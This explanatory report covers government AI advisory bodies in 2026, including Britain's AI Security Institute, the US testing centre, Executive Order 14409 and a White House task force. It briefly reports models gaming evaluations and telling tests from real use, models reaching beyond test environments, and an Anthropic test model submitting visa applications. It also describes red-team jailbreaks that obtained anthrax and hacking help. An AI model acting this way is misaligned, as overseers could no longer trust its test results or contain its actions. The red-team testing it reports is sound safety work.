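# Technical advisory bodies for AI policy: who sits on them, what power they have, and how they keep up with new models

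## What these bodies are and why speed is a problem

A technical advisory body for AI policy is a group of experts whom a government formally asks to inform its decisions about AI, but who cannot make those decisions themselves. Some test AI models in government offices. Others answer a minister's or governor's questions for a few months, warn regulators of a danger, or publish surveys of the science. Governments turn to these experts because the companies that build the newest models hold much of the knowledge about them and replace their models every few months.

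### Frontier models and who decides to release them

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a foundation model as a general-purpose model that takes a great deal of data and computing power to build and can then run many different applications. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability available at the time, so the set changes as more capable models appear. The report's examples for March 2025 included Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the American developer Anthropic, o3 from OpenAI, and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In November 2026, none of these was in the comparison table on Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. A law that listed frontier models by name would have needed rewriting several times between those dates.

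When a developer releases such a model, it usually publishes an announcement with prices and test scores, and a system card, a document that reports the model's capabilities, safety tests, safeguards and known faults. The results in a card come from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations check whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards or legal duties. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's own rules then required it to add safeguards even for use inside the company.

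OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the evaluations and judged the result, which is the normal arrangement. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). These frameworks set out how the companies plan to manage risks as their models improve. Most risk management remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

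The developer also normally decides whether to release a model. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but scrapped it after it fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards in internal tests. Pre-release access allows a government or outside tester to examine a model before the public can use it, but gives them no power to veto its release.

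Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that passed risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had both helped to test those safeguards before the launch by trying to break them, in an effort that took thousands of hours across all the testers. Three days after the launch, the US government issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers.

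According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood it to be a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, and said the technique had found only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. This account comes from the company that lost the business, and the government may have had better reasons than it shared. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Customers began regaining access the next day.

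Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". On 12 June, however, it had only verbal evidence to respond to. An expert body could supply a written finding that both sides could check, if such a body exists and has the necessary access.

### Four kinds of body

Governments have built four main kinds, and they differ most in what their members get to see.

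| Kind of body | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Testing team inside government | Technical staff, access to models (sometimes before release), questions from ministries | Test results |
| Task force or council | Outside experts and a question from a political leader | Advice, usually in a report |
| Statutory panel | Experts appointed under a law, with a remit and access that the law defines | Advice and formal alerts |
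| Panel that publishes assessments | Researchers, existing studies, comments from governments and companies | Public reports on the state of the science |

The AI Security Institute, which took part in the Fable 5 tests, is a testing team. Its staff work for the government, but they still count as an advisory body so long as their results inform someone else's decision. California's working group was a task force. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom asked three heads of research institutions to report on how the state should handle generative AI, and they delivered their report the following June. The European Union's scientific panel is statutory. Its members can send a qualified alert, which is a formal, reasoned warning about a general-purpose AI model, to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models. The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley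 Park in England, comes from an assessing panel.

The categories overlap. The AI Security Institute, for instance, also supplies part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*. But they differ in their access to models. A testing team can discover something about a model that nobody has published, while an assessment panel works from existing research and can hardly write about a model until somebody else has studied it.

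### The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

Technology tends to change faster than the laws and institutions that govern it, which is known as the pacing problem. Even a legislature that understood a new model perfectly would need time to hold hearings, draft a bill and vote.

An older puzzle, the Collingridge dilemma, concerns knowledge. David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in England, described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can change its course easily but cannot predict its effects, which appear only after wide use (the information problem). Once the effects are plain, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive (the power problem).

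Advisers can help with the information problem by testing models early and looking for the first signs of harm. They can do much less about entrenchment, and very little about the length of a parliamentary timetable. An expert body is therefore only a partial answer to the pace of AI, because better information helps only if somebody can act on it in time.

Frontier models only partly fit Collingridge's account. He had in mind a technology that spreads and becomes hard to change over years, whereas Anthropic described Fable 5, three days after its launch, as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A model can now reach mass use before outsiders have had long to study it. But the June directive also took a leading model out of use almost at once, which no government could do with a road network. Such an order works only while the developer runs the model on computers it controls. When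 a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, anyone can keep a copy, and an order to the developer will not remove those copies.

Bommasani and colleagues take the power problem seriously. They use the history of the internet to argue that early choices about design and governance can set a course that later policymakers struggle to change, and they conclude that governments should assess risks early.

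Bengio and colleagues give more equal weight to the risks of acting early and acting late, a problem they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks "is slow to emerge and difficult to assess". Governments that act too soon may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society open to serious harm. Collingridge saw early action as easy but poorly informed. The evidence dilemma adds another drawback, which is that a bad rule can become as hard to remove as a bad technology.

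Waiting may also produce less evidence than hoped. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. OpenAI likewise acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's awareness of evaluations limits what its good alignment results can establish.

Governments can partly avoid this problem by choosing early measures that produce information. Bommasani and colleagues favour rules that make companies publish more about their models, protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harms after release. If the feared harm never appears, these measures will have been a fairly small burden and the government will have learned from them. They also want policymakers to count modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, because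 a government that accepts only observed harm can't act until harm has occurred.

A sceptic could reply that a simulation of a risk is only as good as its assumptions. Bommasani and colleagues concede that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. That gap weakens confident forecasts of danger about as much as it weakens a developer's assurance that a model is safe.

### Releases from April to November 2026

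Anthropic and OpenAI alone account for the following sequence.

- Early April: Anthropic lets a small number of users have Claude Mythos Preview, under what *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* terms "strictly limited distribution".
- 9 June: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 for general use, built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, in Axios' account.
- About 1 July: Anthropic introduces Claude Sonnet 5, an item in Anthropic's *Newsroom* beside the notice of Fable 5's return.
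- 1 September: Fable 5.1 becomes generally available, and Mythos 5.1 goes to vetted partners, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).
- 3 September: OpenAI starts to roll out GPT-6 Astra, first to a few organisations and then to paying users, under the plan in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.
- 22 September: OpenAI adds two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the Astra system card.
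- 26 October: OpenAI publishes safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).
- 9 November: Anthropic upgrades both its top models in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).
- 17 November: OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, with the safety results in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

The list leaves out Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus models, but its dates show how quickly new models are replaced. Fable 5 had a successor after 84 days, Fable 5.1 after 69, and GPT-6 Astra after 75.

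Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. By Anthropic's figures, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1, and 64.9% on a robotics simulation, up from 27.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra was also a point release, but Rojas notes that it was the first model OpenAI had released to the public that met the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. An official who had just finished studying the September model therefore had a new category of risk to learn about in November.

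The documents also change after release. OpenAI amended the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in the month of its publication, and one amendment corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured evaluation. An adviser who used the original scores to brief a minister would have passed on wrong numbers.

California's working group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and the final text on 17 June. The 91 days of comment and revision in between were longer than any of the three replaced models spent as the newest in its line. The group's work is still not obsolete, because its principles have aged far better than its list of example models.

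Statements about what models can do are more likely to go out of date. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Four months later Anthropic was advertising Fable 5 for tasks that last days. The gap between the two figures surely overstates the progress, because one is a company's pitch and the other is a measure of reliability. Still, Anthropic's claim would have to be discounted very heavily for the February figure to be a safe basis for a decision in the autumn.

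### Who should advise, with what power, and on what timetable

The best-informed candidates are practitioners, meaning people who have recently trained, tested, secured or deployed advanced AI models. Many of them work for the developers or own shares in them. This is a conflict of interest, which is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias an expert's advice or reasonably appear to. Every contributor to the California report listed a university or the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, as an affiliation. This put some distance between the group and the companies, but probably left the group with less recent inside knowledge.

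A body of good experts can have a great deal of power or none. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and the Californian group offered principles but took no side on any bill. A government could go much further and grant a body binding authority, the legal power to make a decision or to give a recommendation that others must follow. Under a middle course, called comply or explain, the government may reject advice but must publish its reasons, usually by a deadline.

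The timetable may be the hardest part to get right. A yearly report will miss several generations of models, but experts who must respond to every release will have little time for anything else. A government could ask for advice on fixed dates, after each major release, or whenever a tester finds something urgent, and it has to choose before it knows what the next model can do.

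## Testing teams inside government in Britain and the United States

A government can hire practitioners to test a company's model instead of relying on the company's own account of it. Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's testing team as prime minister, told the New York Times that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework" (republished in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). Britain's team is now one of the largest of its kind in the world. The United States has a much smaller team in its Commerce Department and, since June 2026, a separate classified process in which the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, has the main say. Neither country's testers can make a developer hand over a model.

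### Britain's taskforce of 2023

In April 2023 the British government committed an initial £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair, reporting directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The government modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines, and wanted it to have the same speed and freedom to make decisions without long rounds of approval.

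The comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce is limited because the taskforce had a product to buy and could eventually finish its work. A testing team mostly needs people and computers, and it has more work with each new model.

When Hogarth arrived in June, the science department that housed the taskforce had about 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience in the field and had paused a PhD to join. Eleven weeks later, the research team had over 50 years of combined experience, according to *First progress report* (2023), published under the body's new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce. The total had risen to 150 years by the end of October, according to Hogarth's *Second progress report* (2023), and it reached 168 in January 2024.

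Combined experience is a crude measure because it doesn't show how much experience each researcher has or how recently any of them worked on a leading model. But it does show that the government could recruit quickly in a field where people doubted it could recruit at all. In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had said of AI that "there's no one in the government who could get it right".

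The taskforce also had an advisory board, separate from the staff who built and ran its tests. The seven initial board members included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. The others included the director of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), two senior national security officials and a practising family doctor. Board members had other jobs. Yarin Gal, the first research director, was on the staff but kept a professorship at Oxford.

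The fame of a board's members is therefore a poor guide to how well a government can test a model. The board could help the taskforce gain access to the security services and give it some scientific standing, but the evaluations depended on less famous researchers. Hogarth (2024), in *Third progress report*, counted 23 technical researchers and hoped for 50 to 60 by the end of that year.

The taskforce remained part of its department, although people called it a start-up inside government. The department's most senior civil servant answered for its spending, the Treasury's normal controls applied, and ministers answered to Parliament for its work. After the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the government made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute, and later renamed it the AI Security Institute.

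### How the AI Security Institute does its work

The AI Security Institute hires from AI companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. In July 2023 a potential recruit told Hogarth that the taskforce would probably never get someone like Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Irving joined within about seven months and became chief scientist. The institute now lists more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy and operations teams.

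The Star reports that staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. That is a high salary for a civil servant, but many of the researchers turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, and some call their time at the institute a "tour of duty". Short stays help a testing team because new arrivals bring recent knowledge of how the companies work, but they also mean the institute has to keep recruiting.

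*Computing power.* The institute has £66 million a year and priority access to computing resources that cost the government more than £1.5 billion. It needs them because evaluations run with little computing power risk understating what models can do, as it warned in July 2026, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails to break into a network in a short run may succeed if it can work for longer or make more attempts. A tester with too little computing power could therefore report in good faith that a model lacks an ability it has. In October the government announced a further £120 million for the institute, as part of the package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

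Companies provide their models voluntarily. They promised the taskforce early or priority access in June 2023, and at Bletchley nine leading companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. By February 2024 the institute had begun testing unreleased models. The depth of its access is less clear. The institute claims "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches, but The Star reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. Both could be true if companies explain their safeguards but not their training, though outsiders can't check this.

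Some tests measure what a model can do. One is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. Other tests measure whether safeguards hold. In one session in May, four staff asked a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The same team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips.

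Anyone who receives the results needs to know which kind of test produced them, because a model that can carry out an attack but whose safeguards hold presents a different policy problem from a weaker model that will help anybody. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 frontier systems over two years, according to a summary of its annual review on Longterm Wiki, a reference site. By May 2026 it had found major gaps in the safety of every leading model it had tested.

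When Britain's AI Security Institute finds faults in a model, it tells the company that made it, which tries to fix them and reports back. The institute gives national security agencies some findings that it withholds from the public, and publishes much of the rest. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. It has also published a Frontier AI Trends Report based on two years of tests. On 26 October 2026 it posted two studies about AI tools for biology. One found that leaving dangerous material out of the training data makes an openly published biological model safer, though further training may undo the benefit.

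The institute can also advise the prime minister directly. In late November its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but remained "highly uncertain". On 30 November Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee and called for an agreement among the G20 countries, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

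Few advisory bodies have a prime minister repeating their words within days. But the G20 leaders' summit where Burnham hopes to secure the agreement is a year away, and he acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long. The letter was also an expert judgement about the future, which draws on test results but goes well beyond them. A prime minister who treated it as a measurement would be giving it more weight than its authors did.

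The institute has responded less promptly to members of Parliament. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained in September to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date in the recess, when members would be away. Byrne chairs the House of Commons committee that wanted the evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. An institute with direct access to the prime minister has less incentive to maintain good relations with a committee, even though ministers answer to Parliament for its work.

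### The loss of access in September 2026

The agreements are voluntary, and in September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners without first submitting it to the British institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release only the week before (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

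Later that month the problem also affected OpenAI. The White House wanted an American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute could test them, and the reason given was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, said that the institute would keep its pre-release access after all (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

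The interruption lasted only a few weeks, but at the pace of 2026 that is long enough to miss a model. It also showed that the US government could cut off the institute's access by asking the companies, which are based in the United States, to wait. The institute had more money and more published work than its American counterpart, but this didn't help, because Britain had no legal right to access the models.

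The institute's dependence on companies' goodwill may also affect how it behaves. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. Companies might share less with the institute if its findings led to penalties, but people will reasonably ask what the tests are for if the findings never have consequences. Britain could settle this by legally requiring companies to give access, but the models it most wants to see belong to foreign companies whose own government might object.

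### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration created the American team within the Commerce Department as the AI Safety Institute, and leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following a presidential order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). Despite the new name, the centre's work isn't limited to machines cleverer than people.

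CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News. In April 2026 the government hired a director for the center and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of its parent institute has also served as CAISI's acting director.

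The centre has stopped publishing its research as well. In August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. By then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company that wants customers to believe its safety claims benefits from a tester they trust.

The Associated Press wrote in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

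Both sides have a point. The British experience lends the second some support, since the institute has gained a great deal from its closeness to the prime minister, and its first chair reported to Downing Street from the start. But that arrangement was public, and the institute kept publishing. An informal reporting line makes it hard for Congress to find out who asked for what, and once a centre stops publishing, nobody outside can compare its findings with what officials later say about them. The halt in publication seems to have come before the new reporting line, so the reporting line probably doesn't explain it. Together, though, they remove most of the ways an outsider could notice interference.

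### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Much of the order concerns defending government computers. Section 3, on new models, gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process with the following steps.

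1. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The government assesses the model's advanced cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the NSA decides whether the model crosses the threshold, after consulting other officials.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
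4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who receive early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. News reports have often described the window as a preview before public release, which can be misleading. "Up to" sets a maximum, so a developer that gives the government three days has stayed within the framework. The order does not specify when the window opens if a developer skips the partner stage.

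The length of the window was heavily negotiated. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Several leading models of 2026 had successors in less than 90 days. But 30 days is not long for testers, particularly if the best evaluations are slow and expensive.

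The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not become a covered frontier model just because it made biological weapons easier to build or could speed up AI research by itself. The British institute tests for a much wider range of risks, including chemical and biological misuse, loss of control and the manipulation of people.

The order also gives the government's civilian testers no guaranteed part in its most important judgement about a new model, which is whether to designate it. The order does not name CAISI, as the centre was then called. The head of CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a consulting role in the design of the process, through the Commerce Department. But the NSA director does not have to consult NIST or the Commerce Department before designating a model.

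None of this gives the government a veto. Before the May draft, some officials had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that both the draft and the final order ruled that out. The final order says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or clearance for new models.

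*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the framework as voluntary in form but notes how much machinery it creates, and its subtitle refers to "mandatory implications". Ten days after the signing, the government issued its export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive rested on separate legal authority, and the agencies still had seven weeks to design the new process. But it gave developers another reason to cooperate, and they are now less free to refuse than the order's wording suggests, because they know the government has much more forceful powers available.

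By 3 August the administration had finished the framework and was preparing to discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details. Later that week, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details remained confidential. In September President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a separate voluntary safety pact. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies were policing themselves.

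### How the two countries compare

| | Britain: AI Security Institute | United States: CAISSI and the Order 14409 process |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Voluntary; interrupted in September 2026 | Voluntary; up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Publication | Regular studies and a trends report; some findings stay private | CAISSI has stopped publishing; the benchmark is classified |
| Independence | Part of a ministry; directors advise the prime minister openly | CAISSI staff report informally to the White House; the NSA director designates models |
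| Legal power over developers | None | None under the order; export controls lie outside it |
| Annual budget | £66 million, before the £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million for CAISSI |

The British and American teams differ most in what they publish. Outside scientists can read the British institute's studies and point out mistakes. They can also check whether its warnings to ministers match its published results. The two teams have almost the same legal power, although the American government can put far more pressure on American companies.

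Independence is harder to compare, because a tester can be independent of the companies and still depend on the government. Both teams employ civil servants, and a minister or president could cut either budget. The British institute looks freer, but its most prominent recent advice also suited a prime minister who wanted an international agreement. Having to publish a finding that embarrasses the government will test its independence more. The institute at least gets its money from the state rather than from the companies it tests, and rules on its staff's financial interests are supposed to deal with the remaining ties to those companies.

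### Secrecy and its critics

The American government has only partly explained why it wants secrecy. The order makes access subject to protections for confidentiality, intellectual property and cybersecurity, and one of its aims is to protect American inventions from theft by adversaries. An unreleased frontier model is worth so much money that a developer would be foolish to hand one over without such protections. The government doesn't say in the order why the benchmark has to be classified. One plausible reason is that a good test of hacking ability may contain working methods of attack. Another is that if the tasks leaked, a developer could train a model on them and spoil the measurement, or a hostile state could learn what worries the NSA.

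These reasons apply to the contents of the tests and the models, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding who qualifies as a trusted partner or for halting CAISSI's reports altogether. The British institute deals with similar dangers by withholding sensitive results and publishing others. When the Associated Press asked about CAISSI, the White House did not answer its specific questions, and instead pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

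The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) set out a more detailed objection. The director of the NSA helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so no qualified person outside the process can catch an error. The government has published no definition of a covered frontier model beyond the reference to a classified threshold. It has also published no criteria for trusted partners, so outsiders can't assess whether the firms that receive early access deserve it. A bank or power company that can search its own software with a new model months before its rivals has a commercial advantage, and the government helps decide who gets it.

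The federation accepts that the benchmark will stay classified. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit bodies that work for the government under long-term contracts. The federation's candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the heads of the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

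Outside assessors would probably catch technical mistakes. They would be a weaker defence against political pressure, because the Defense Department, which would appoint them, is also the NSA's parent department. The federation concedes that an extra layer takes time and resources. If the assessment had to fit into the same 30 days, each tester might have less time.

The proposal on trusted partners has fewer drawbacks. Criteria for choosing a hospital or a power company needn't reveal anything about a model's abilities or the benchmark, so the usual reasons for secrecy hardly apply. Publishing the criteria would also give NIST, which has little say over the benchmark, a defined job in the process.

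## Task forces and councils that report to political leaders

A president can appoint a task force much faster than a government can build a testing team, which takes money and months of recruiting. The leader chooses the members, gives them a question and a deadline, and receives a report. Legislatures appoint similar groups to advise them.

A president can create an advisory group by executive order or even a social media post, and the next president can undo either in a day. A group that Congress creates by statute is safer, although Congress can still stop funding it. The founding document, or a later charter, normally sets out the group's mandate, members and deadline, but it seldom obliges the leader to do anything with the report.

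The most prominent current example is the US Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Much of its work follows from a safety accord he had signed with six AI companies five days earlier.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence runs to two pages, one of them for signatures. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list. Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to set up four layers of checks:

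1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
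4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal audit, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But the law requires these checks in finance, and a regulator can punish a company that fakes them. The accord, by contrast, is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text leaves open whether the measures could later become law.

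The accord followed months in which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as the point when self-regulation became Washington's formal response to those failures. The signatories and the president's circle disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

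Some officials think the accord is stronger than it looks. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, one of the Force's leaders, is among those who believe outside audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law. Presumably they mean that a company could be sued for misleading investors about an auditor's findings. That would help only if the auditor found and recorded the problem and investors then learned of it. In Mascellino's account of the four layers, the reports go no further than the board. The government would need another way to learn about a dangerous model, and the Force is now trying to build one.

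### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Force on social media, writing that it would coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead and protect the interests of all Americans (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). He told it to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. It reports to him and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The News International pointed out the next day that he hadn't said what powers it would have (*Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

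Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had given the Wall Street Journal a slightly fuller account of the mandate. The group would have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to "determine the federal government's responsibility", in the newspaper's words, as quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). AFP's headline, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), gives another part of the brief. The group can still recommend some regulation, but it has been told in advance that its patron worries more about too much regulation than too little.

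Clayton, a lawyer, leads the Force with three other officials. Andrew Ferguson, also a lawyer, chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, is the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Kupor, a former Silicon Valley investor, runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources department. None of the four is a practitioner. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

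*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started the 120 days. The leaders then divided up the work, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). The 120 days end on 12 February 2027.

| Work | Who leads it |
|---|---|
| Reporting and response, including a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | Michael |
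| Critical infrastructure | Kupor |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Ferguson |
| Implementing the White House accord | Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director |
| Study of AI risks | Sacks |

The Force is only partly an advisory body. The group has no stated power over companies, but its members have a lot of power in their regular jobs. Ferguson, for example, chairs the committee that considers who should answer for a model's behaviour, and he also runs an agency that can open an investigation. Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing.

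The leaders used some of this influence before the first meeting. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that they sent AI companies a message that week, warning that they would not tolerate late reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Yet participants discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg. So companies know that the government expects prompt incident reports, but it has not yet told them how soon to report or what happens if a company disagrees about what counts as an incident. Michael's committee could answer both questions fairly quickly, and a working reporting system might be more useful than the final report.

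The Force also has to settle an argument inside the administration. Curi reports that Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some oversight, including the Commerce Department's voluntary model reviews, while Sacks and Michael worry that regulation would slow development or reduce competition. Kupor has argued that fixed legislation could become obsolete immediately. Clayton may let companies set up their own self-regulatory organisation, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

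### Where the Force gets its technical knowledge

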